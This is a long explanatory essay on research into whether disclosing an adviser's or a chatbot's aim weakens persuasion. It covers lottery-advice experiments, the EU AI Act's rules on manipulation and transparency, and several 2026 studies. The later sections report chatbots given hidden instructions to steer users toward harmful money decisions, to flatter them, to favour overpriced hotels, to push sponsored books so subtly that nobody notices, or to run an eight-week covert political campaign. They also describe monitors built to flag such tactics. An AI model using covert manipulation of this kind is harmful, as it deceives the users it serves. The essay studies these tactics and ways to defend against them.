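Disclosure can also lead people to follow advice they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited passers-by in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger who had to choose between two lotteries. One lottery had clearly better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot test preferred it. The choosers could read the full list of prizes, so they did not depend on the adviser for information.

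When advisers had nothing to gain, only 7 per cent of choosers picked the worse lottery. Other advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked the worse lottery, and most of them recommended it. With these advisers, 42 per cent of choosers picked the worse lottery when the adviser did not disclose the conflict of interest, and 76 per cent when the adviser did. The conflict therefore raised the share by 35 percentage points without disclosure and by 69 points with it, a survival ratio of about 2.

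Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of refusing a beggar face to face. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but choosers can hear it as a request to choose B.

Four further experiments changed the stakes, the source of the disclosure and the privacy of the choice.

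| Experiment | How choosers learned of the conflict | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes | They did not | 30% |
| | From the adviser | 75% |
| Source of the disclosure | From the researchers | 53% |
| | From the adviser | 75% |
| Adviser's knowledge | From the researchers, adviser unaware | 43% |
| | From the researchers, adviser aware | 60% |
| | From the adviser | 77% |
| Private choice | They did not | 12% |
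| | From the adviser | 42% |
| Public choice, then a private second choice | They did not | 21%, then 21% |
| | From the adviser | 71%, then 41% |

Choosers resisted the advice most when the adviser did not know they had been warned, or when they could decide in private. Much of the extra compliance therefore came from the social situation. The prizes were small, and people might comply less when their savings or health are at stake. But when Sah and colleagues raised the top prize to a $50 voucher, the effect did not weaken.

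These experiments offer less support for the idea that disclosure makes advice worse. Advisers recommended the worse lottery slightly more often after disclosure in the first two experiments and slightly less often in the last, but none of these differences was statistically significant. However, they could only recommend one of two lotteries, whereas an adviser estimating the value of a jar of coins can always name a higher figure.

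One result from the first experiment does fit the idea of moral licence. Advisers whose partner had chosen the worse lottery could then pick either lottery for themselves. The better one was picked by 62 per cent of those who had disclosed and 33 per cent of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who had not disclosed were trying to convince themselves that they had not misled anyone, and that disclosure relieved the others of guilt.

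### Knowing, wanting and being able

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that awareness of a bias is not enough to correct it. As Wilson and colleagues summarise the account, people must also want to correct the bias, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response.

A disclosure mainly tells people about the influence. The students with identification numbers knew about anchoring, and many knew its direction, but they couldn't tell how much it had affected them. Chan and Sengupta's students could correct what they said about the store but not how much they liked it. The clients with coin jars did not know how much to discount the advice. The people choosing between lotteries could easily have picked the better one, but many cared more about avoiding an awkward refusal.

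People who know about an influence can also correct too much. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fritz Strack and others on priming, in which an earlier task brings certain personality traits to mind and this affects people's impression of someone they read about. When the researchers reminded participants of the task, their impressions moved too far in the opposite direction. The survival ratio would be negative, although these participants judged the person no more accurately than those who had corrected too little.

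An influence should therefore disappear after disclosure only if people know about it, want to remove it and can correct for it accurately. If it survives, at least one of these conditions was not met, but the ratio does not show which. For example, people may not want to undo the effect of a good argument, or may want to undo the effect of an anchor and fail. Researchers could begin to tell these cases apart by asking participants whether they wanted the influence to affect their answer.

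### Awareness in the EU AI Act

European law does not treat a person's awareness of a technique as a complete defence. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

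The Act does not define manipulative techniques. Recital 29, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, includes techniques that people do not consciously notice, as well as cases where people are aware of a technique but "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist" it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not legally binding, follow the same approach. The Commission accepts that some manipulative techniques work on people who are conscious of them. A footnote adds that deep fakes and chatbots may significantly distort behaviour despite notices saying what they are. A company could therefore label its chatbot as an AI and still break the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the recital as covering even subliminal techniques that people know about but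 cannot resist.

Secrecy still matters in the guidelines. The European Commission describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", and says that in persuasion people are aware of the attempt and can freely choose it. It gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques, which does not count as manipulative if it operates openly and users freely consent. The difference seems to be that these users want the effect, while the people the recital protects may want to resist it and be unable to.

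Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, took a similar view while the law was still in draft. They considered covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warned against relying on it too heavily, citing guilt trips as an exception.

An influence that still works after disclosure looks more legitimate under the publicity test, but under the recital the same result could help show that people were unable to resist it. Suppose an AI shopping assistant tells customers that it shows them a meaningless high number to raise what they are willing to pay, and they pay just as much as before. The survival ratio is 1, but a regulator might reasonably see that as evidence against the company.

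The assistant would probably remain legal if it added only a few euros to each purchase, because the ban also requires significant harm. For the same reason, the European Commission distinguishes between a companion app whose human-like design only makes it more engaging and one that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. Because a tactic can be manipulative without doing enough harm to be banned, the law cannot supply a general definition of manipulation.

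### Were the disclosures too thin?

A defender of the publicity test could reply that the influence survived in these experiments because part of it was still hidden. Wilson and colleagues told students that a number might raise their estimates, but not by how much. Chan and Sengupta's students could see the store's motive, but nobody told them that their liking for the store might outlast their scepticism. The people estimating the coins knew about the adviser's bonus but not his tendency to exaggerate.

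The reply is partly convincing. Wilson and colleagues expected their warnings to fail partly because students did not know how large the effect was. They also tested the prize and the warnings in separate experiments, so no group had both a detailed warning and a reward for accuracy. Similarly, warning users that an AI writing tool's suggestions favour one side of an issue may not help them judge how much the suggestions have changed their views.

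Defenders of the test can't dismiss every surviving effect by saying that the disclosure was incomplete, because then no experiment could count against the test. They would have to say in advance what a full disclosure contains. A reasonable standard would include the persuader's aim, how the tactic works, and the direction and typical size of its effect. Researchers would then check that participants understood all this, ask whether they wanted to avoid the influence, and pay them for accurate answers.

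The reply would be wrong if people who met all these conditions still responded differently from people who had never encountered the tactic. Researchers could test this with the identification numbers by telling students that the number typically raises estimates by about 500, and letting them practise on other questions with feedback. If these students still guessed well above 219, a lack of information could not explain it. A test of flattery would need a second measurement some days later, because the liking may outlast the correction.

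Researchers would also have to look at individuals as well as the average. Suppose an anchor raises one person's estimate by 1,000 and leaves another's unchanged. If both subtract the average effect of 500, the average estimate returns to where it would have been without the anchor, and the survival ratio is 0. But the first person's estimate is still 500 higher than it would have been, and the second person's is now 500 lower.

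## Does telling people an AI chatbot's aim weaken its persuasion?

In experiments reported by three teams in 2026, a short warning before the conversation weakened a chatbot's influence by roughly a quarter to a half. These results seem to conflict with the publicity test, which predicts that people who learn the aim of a chatbot that argues from accurate evidence should still find it about as convincing as before. By contrast, random numbers and insincere compliments still influence people who know about them, although they give nobody a good reason to change their mind.

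### What Article 50 requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr built their experiment around Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect two days after they finished collecting data. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, a company can leave this out only if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Otherwise the company must tell people clearly, no later than the start of their first interaction.

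The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* covers the rule that people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission expects this notice to help people decide how to deal with the system and how far to trust it. The rule applies only to systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange with people, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission says regulators should interpret the exception to the rule narrowly because it deprives people of information.

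Article 50 does not require providers to disclose a chatbot's aim. If a drinks company instructed a chatbot to argue against a sugar tax, an ordinary AI label would satisfy the rule. The EU's rules on political advertising go further, requiring advertisements to name their sponsor and, if the sponsor used personal data to target people, to explain the main targeting criteria. Those rules do not cover chatbots, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what might happen if providers had to make similar disclosures about a chatbot's aim.

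### An AI label and a fuller disclosure

One group saw no card before the chat. A second group saw a card with only the European Commission's "AI generated" badge. A third group saw a longer card that also included the chatbot's aim, the opening part of its instructions, and a statement that it would try to strengthen the support of people who already agreed with the policy.

Every group talked to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to lead with strong evidence that the person was unlikely to know and not to rely on emotional appeals. These instructions came from an earlier British study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who had found them the most persuasive of those they tried.

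Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no card, and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label. It rose by 6.3 points among those who also saw the aim and instructions.

The small gap between the first two groups could easily be chance, but that does not show that the label had no effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After adjusting for the groups' slightly different starting attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point limits, so an effect that large is unlikely.

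The longer card reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. The cards were otherwise identical, so the extra text caused the drop. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, but this is only limited evidence that the effect was consistent across them. With only about 25 people per policy, the researchers used a method that pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely.

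The table shows what else changed when people saw the longer card instead of the shorter one.

| Measure | Scale | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0–100 | −6.8 | −9.3 to −4.4 |
| Awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 1–7 | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Counterarguing | 1–7 | +0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Perceived manipulation | 1–7 | +0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0–100 | −5.0 | −7.8 to −2.3 |
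| Anger | 1–7 | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1–7 | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| Support for penalising the campaign | 1–7 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.51 |

People who saw the longer card also disagreed more openly. In their messages, 15.5 per cent used phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with about 7 per cent of the others. The longer-card group also wrote slightly more messages on average (3.4 against 3.0 in the group with no card), so the disclosure did not work by making them give up early.

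Anger hardly changed. People who saw the longer card scored 0.15 points higher than those who saw no card, a barely statistically significant difference. Average anger was between 1.7 and 1.9 on the seven-point scale in all three groups, so very few people can have been furious.

People who had read the instructions rated the chatbot as more manipulative, although it followed the same instructions in every group. Their average rating was only about 3.2 out of 7. Ratings like these are a poor independent check on the publicity test, because the disclosure itself raises them. If people resisted a disclosed chatbot and also called it manipulative, both results would be effects of the disclosure.

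The card also damaged the reputation of the campaign supposedly behind the chatbot. A charity that disclosed its chatbot's purpose might therefore persuade fewer people and lose some goodwill, while a rival that used only the AI label would avoid both effects.

### Were the chatbot's facts accurate?

The drop would be easy to explain if the chatbot had relied on falsehoods. To check, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had one AI model pick out 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and another compare them with sources on the web. The second model scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 95.7 per cent were accurate, with little difference between the groups. Hackenburg's team had developed the procedure and found that its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

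Older models made more errors when persuading people. When Hackenburg's team gave similar instructions to a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate. In the newer experiment, the disclosure halved the chatbot's influence even though most of its claims were accurate.

An accurate case can still be misleading. A chatbot arguing for a higher speed limit could cite five sound studies on journey times and leave out everything known about deaths. The fact-check would rate this case as fully accurate, because it covered each claim separately and did not account for missing evidence. The chatbot had instructions to argue for one side, so its evidence was probably selective, and people who read the longer card had good reason to suspect this.

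### Limits of the British experiment

The longer card disclosed several things at once, and any of them could have caused most of the drop. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might put people off more than the purpose itself. If so, a company that left out that instruction might lose less influence by disclosing its instructions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also favoured policies on which chatbots had already shifted opinions most, choosing four from each of 15 areas among the 688 policies in Hackenburg's study. This gave the disclosure a substantial effect to reduce, but the 12.6 points are higher than we should expect on a typical policy. The longer card reduced persuasion by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half of their 60 policies and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half. The reduction therefore does not seem to depend on the most persuadable policies,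 although even the less persuadable half had scored above average in the earlier study.

Each person saw the card once. People who see the same warning every day might stop reading it, as many have with cookie notices. The experiment also used only one model and one style of persuasion, and its participants were British, although the rule it tested is European.

Of the people who saw the longer card, 79 per cent correctly remembered its message at the end. If the card affected only those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds of the chatbot's effect. People who saw no card were already fairly aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, averaging about 4.6 out of 7. As in the experiments on defaults, this overlap in awareness between the groups may have hidden part of the disclosure's effect.

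Outside an experiment, the disclosure would also depend on the honesty of the chatbot's operator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could mislead users about the chatbot's purpose, and they recommend that such disclosures be legally binding and open to audit.

### When people learn only that it is an AI

The simplest explanation for the label's failure is that people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In the British experiment, 98 per cent of participants who saw no card knew this, and almost 30 per cent of them remembered an AI label that they had never seen.

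This cannot be the whole explanation, because labels also make little difference when people are unsure who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

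Almost 95 per cent of people who saw the AI label thought an AI had written the argument, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw no label. But the label made no significant difference to persuasion. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

Telling people they were talking to an AI also seemed to make little difference in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it using evidence. Half the conditions introduced the chatbot as an AI and half as an "expert", which many participants took to mean a person. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and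 about 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels.

At least one study is an exception. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on beliefs about COVID-19. Confidence in these beliefs fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that public attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since the earlier study.

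The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would have made the human label look more effective. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, which is reassuring, but none of these measures suspicion directly.

The comparison with a supposed human also differs from the one Article 50 raises, which is between an AI label and no label. The false human label may have made the chatbot more persuasive than it would have been with no label. Testing whether an honest AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive therefore requires a group that sees no label, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

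### A general warning about AI persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two US studies with 3,208 people in total. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It did not mention any particular chatbot's instructions.

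In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome measure combined their answers to four questions about housing with their choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

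Another group in the second study read the general warning plus a statement of which way the AI had been instructed to persuade them. This combined warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, barely more than the general warning did. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs about 3 points either way, so naming the direction could still have an effect. The extra information may have added little because people could usually tell which side the chatbot was arguing for as soon as it began.

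Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 36.8 to 59.5), or 45.9 per cent for the general warning alone. They divided each reduction by the change in the corresponding unwarned group, then combined the results. The combined reduction was only 2.1 points because the chatbot moved opinions much less on some topics than on others.

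The percentages also rest on an imperfect measure of persuasion. The chatbot argued against each person's first answer, unless that answer was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them, and that drift would look like persuasion in these studies. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the problem. It does not undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned people, because both groups should drift equally.

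Drift, meaning opinion change that would have happened without the chatbot, could make a warning look less effective than it was. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points towards the chatbot's position and warned people move 4, but 2 points in each group are drift. The chatbot then persuaded the unwarned group by 6 points and the warned group by 2, so the warning removed two-thirds of the effect rather than the half you would calculate without subtracting drift.

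In the first study, Orchinik and Rand randomly told the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals, which is the study's most useful feature for the publicity test. If disclosure exposes manipulation, we might expect the warning to weaken emotional appeals more than factual ones. They plot a separate estimate for each style but do not report the numbers. They report that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics and studies, but only two of the 32 estimates in that test come from the first study, so it could easily miss a difference between the two styles.

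Even a clear difference between factual and emotional appeals would be only rough evidence of a difference between legitimate persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot can use emotion legitimately, for instance by describing what eviction is like for a family, and it can mislead people with facts.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by an estimated 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without making them suspicious of AI in general. But a measure of general trust could miss distrust on a particular topic, since someone can trust AI to help with recipes and still reject everything it says about housing. The studies also cannot show whether the warning made people more discerning, because they did not compare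 its effects on good and bad arguments.

### A warning about political bias

The third experiment tests what happens when a warning damages trust in a chatbot instructed to be truthful. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, including that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants discussed one claim they believed. Their discussion partner was GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence or deceiving them.

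Before the conversation, one group saw no information and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, leaning left for Republicans and right for Democrats. One of these two groups received a stronger warning, which added facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

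Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, by 0.93 among those who saw the milder partisan warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The milder warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23 per cent (95 per cent interval 9 to 35), or 0.18 standard deviations, and the stronger one by 28 per cent (16 to 40), or 0.22 standard deviations.

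The stronger warning's average effect looks fairly mild, but it had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had firmly believed the claim, 34.4 per cent gave it up entirely when they saw no information, compared with 22.1 per cent after the stronger warning. The warning therefore prevented about a third of these reversals.

These warnings told people that the chatbot might lean towards the other party, but its actual goal was to defend economists' views, so the warnings did not disclose its aim. The researchers chose the six topics so that economists' views would not all suit one party. Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, and the warnings' effects did not differ significantly between the two parties. Evidently, a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without accurately describing what the chatbot is trying to do.

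The more even-handed caution about bias reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning did. Warnings therefore seem to matter more when they give people a reason to think the chatbot is against them than when they are only about AI making mistakes.

As in the British experiment, people resisted by arguing. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of simply dismissing the chatbot. The stronger warning also slightly lowered people's general trust in AI, by 0.10 standard deviations, which Orchinik and Rand's warning did not.

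The British experiment and this one show that a warning can weaken persuasion that relies on facts. The survival ratios are about 0.5 for the chatbot whose aim and instructions people saw, and 0.72 for the one that people thought was politically biased. So a ratio well below 1 is not enough to identify manipulation, which was also true in the older forewarning experiments.

### An exception for conspiracy theories

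A chatbot's factual arguments can still persuade people who know its aim. In *Just the facts*, an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory. The conversation reduced belief even when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds. It also reduced belief when the researchers asked people to debate the AI. According to Nautilus, these participants were supposed to convince the AI that the conspiracy theory was true while it tried to convince them that it was false.

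The only version that failed was one in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any evidence against the theory. The influence therefore depended on evidence, and it survived openness about the AI's aim, which is close to what the publicity test predicts for legitimate persuasion. But each of the eight versions probably had only about 160 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate loss of influence.

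Across these experiments, disclosure reduced persuasion most on ordinary policy questions, less on questions where economists agree, and had no clear effect on conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that the evidence was more one-sided on the topics where persuasion held up better. There is a great deal of evidence against the belief that the Moon landings were faked and very little for it, so a chatbot arguing against that belief has little need to leave anything out. Studies of the minimum wage conflict, so a chatbot can be accurate and still cite only the ones that support its side.

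The disclosures differed too, so the pattern is only suggestive. British participants read that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, the Americans in the economics experiment read that it might favour their political opponents, and those discussing conspiracy theories read that its aim was to change their minds. Telling people that a chatbot will try to change their minds may sound like part of a fair debate, and so arouse less suspicion than telling them it was instructed to hide its aim.

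### Would disclosure matter as much in everyday use?

All of these conversations took place in surveys, where people had agreed to discuss an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that this makes a chatbot look far more influential than it is in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose AI assistant. For eight weeks, they secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

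The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of openness because the amount of discussion also differed. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while 40 per cent of people in the secret campaign never had a conversation that mentioned it. Even those whose assistant was instructed to favour the policy averaged only three conversations that did.

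Outside a survey, the main obstacle to persuasion may therefore be getting people to talk to the chatbot at all, and disclosure could affect that too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot before moving on. Only 5 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on screen, but participants had signed up for a paid survey. A voter who sees the same card on a campaign's website can close the page before the chatbot presents any facts.

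## Does an AI's influence survive when its steering is exposed?

Exposing an AI's steering removed most of its influence in one 2026 experiment, but two other studies published that year found no reliable reduction. In the earlier political experiments, people could usually tell which side the chatbot was on once it began to argue. The AI in the 2026 studies posed as a neutral adviser, shop assistant or writing tool, so disclosure could tell people more.

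### Flagging a chatbot's tactics as it uses them

In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing their money. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, for example high-risk decisions if they asked about money. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

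Participants rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. They then chose a topic from those they had rated lowest, sent the chatbot seven to ten messages, and rated the statement again. A higher second rating meant they had moved towards the belief the chatbot was promoting.

About half the participants used DISARM, an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics. After the third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a tactic. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be affecting the participant and what hidden incentive it might serve. Participants could also open a running summary designed like a nutrition label.

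Belief in the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points among people who saw no flags and by 3.3 points among those who saw them. The survival ratio is about 0.22, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.41. That is well below the 0.5 for the British chatbot whose aim and instructions people saw. It is the kind of result the publicity test predicts for manipulation.

As in Orchinik and Rand's studies, some of the movement in both groups was probably drift, because people chose from topics on which they had given low ratings. Without the drift, the ratio would be even lower. A group that talked to an honest chatbot would have shown how large the drift was.

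The chatbot also had instructions to back off when someone resisted. If the flags led people to resist, the chatbot would then have pushed them less. The ratio would therefore reflect the chatbot backing off as well as people's scepticism, just as the results of the coin-jar experiments reflected both the clients' scepticism and the advisers' exaggeration.

The flags labelled the chatbot's replies as manipulative and explained the possible harm, and the summary described what a healthier assistant would have done. This makes DISARM closer to inoculation than to a bare disclosure, which would only reveal facts about the chatbot. The researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so we cannot tell which of them reduced the influence.

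No one saw these flags on honest advice, either. A tag reading "emotional pressure" might also have put people off a sound case for an index fund. Without this comparison, the low ratio doesn't show whether people resisted the advice because it was manipulative or because it was labelled that way.

### What people did when they saw the flags

On a seven-point scale, people who saw the flags rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 among people who did not see them, and rated its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). The flags reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their intention to act on its advice. People's confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

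Few people confronted the chatbot about its motives. Of the 1,927 messages the researchers classified from the flagged conversations, 40.5 per cent contained no resistance, 28.4 per cent disputed what the chatbot said, for example by asking for sources, and 4.6 per cent challenged its intentions. One participant told it, "I need objective advice, not flattery."

People who cooperated more tended to move further towards the chatbot's position (correlation 0.28). Those who disputed its claims tended to move less, while challenging its motives had no clear relationship with the direction of change. Arguing may have protected people, but people who were already hard to persuade may also have argued more. The average influence fell sharply even though many messages showed no open resistance, so researchers cannot judge whether a disclosure worked by reading the transcripts for objections.

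### Who decides which replies are manipulative?

In DISARM, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and which hidden incentive to use, if any, before writing each reply. The interface built its flags from that plan rather than by detecting manipulation in the conversation. The researchers call this an oracle design because it lets them study disclosure without depending on a detector's accuracy.

They also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled them too. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two judges who each flag half of the replies would agree on about 50 per cent by chance, so if they agree on 70 per cent, kappa is 0.4.

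The two researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, which is moderate at best. The language model's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, which is hardly better than chance. The drop from 15.3 points to 3.3 therefore shows how well flags might work if they were based on inside knowledge of the chatbot's plans, which a company running a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to supply.

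Even knowing which tactics the chatbot planned doesn't perfectly reveal which ones it used. It might plan to use scarcity and then write a sentence that applies no pressure, or it might flatter someone without having planned to. Moderate agreement between the human judges could mean that the tactics were subtle, that the categories overlapped, or that some planned tactics did not appear in the text. In pilot interviews with 12 people, nobody rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. But people may accept a plausible label for a vague feeling even when the label is wrong.

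If most advice is honest, an inaccurate detector's warnings could be mostly false. Suppose 50 replies in 1,000 are manipulative, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 45 manipulative replies and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. If those warnings were as powerful as DISARM's, they would turn people against a lot of good advice.

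The detector problem also limits the publicity test. To disclose a manipulative tactic, researchers must first decide that a reply contains one, which is much of what the test was meant to help them determine. Aim disclosure avoids this because researchers can tell people a chatbot's instructions without judging its sentences.

### Alerts from a working detector

A separate monitor can still help when the manipulation is easier to recognise. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sat beside a chat window and barked when a language model detected a manipulative message. Unlike DISARM, this model had only the text of the conversation.

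In the experiment, 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, the chatbot followed the researchers' instructions to flatter the user, claim human memories, slip in an unrelated topic, give harmful advice, or favour one product. In one case, it favoured a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. It called that hotel "a boutique gem" and described it in two or three warm sentences, but gave the alternative a single plain one.

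Two human judges largely agreed about which messages were manipulative (kappa = 0.78). In a sample of 150 messages, each judge recognised 45 of the 51 scripted to be manipulative and wrongly flagged 2 of the 99 neutral ones. These tactics were much more standardised than DISARM's, which probably explains most of the difference. Manipulation therefore seems hardest to detect when it is subtle, which is when people most need help.

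People went along with 71.7 per cent of the chatbot's steered suggestions without alerts, and 53.7 per cent with alerts they could dismiss. When each alert required a written reply before the chat could continue, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. A briefing about the tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance, even when people also practised writing a manipulative message.

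These results favour timely warnings over general ones, but each version had only about 30 participants, so the ranking could easily change in a larger experiment. We also can't calculate a survival ratio from the percentages, because people would have accepted some of the suggestions without any manipulation. Someone planning a week in Paris might agree to visit a museum whether or not the chatbot had praised her taste.

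The alerts that changed people's choices did not make them report more awareness of manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout the chat, but 80 per cent never correctly flagged one. Perhaps the alerts made people pause before agreeing without leading them to work out what was wrong. If so, a warning can reduce influence without giving people the understanding that the publicity test assumes.

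### A shop assistant with something to sell

A warning made much less difference when the influence was commercial. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored.

One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either described all the books neutrally, with the sponsored one first, or had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored one.

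Some people used a persuasive chatbot and received no disclosure. Others read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people so subtly that they would not notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
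| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no disclosure | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

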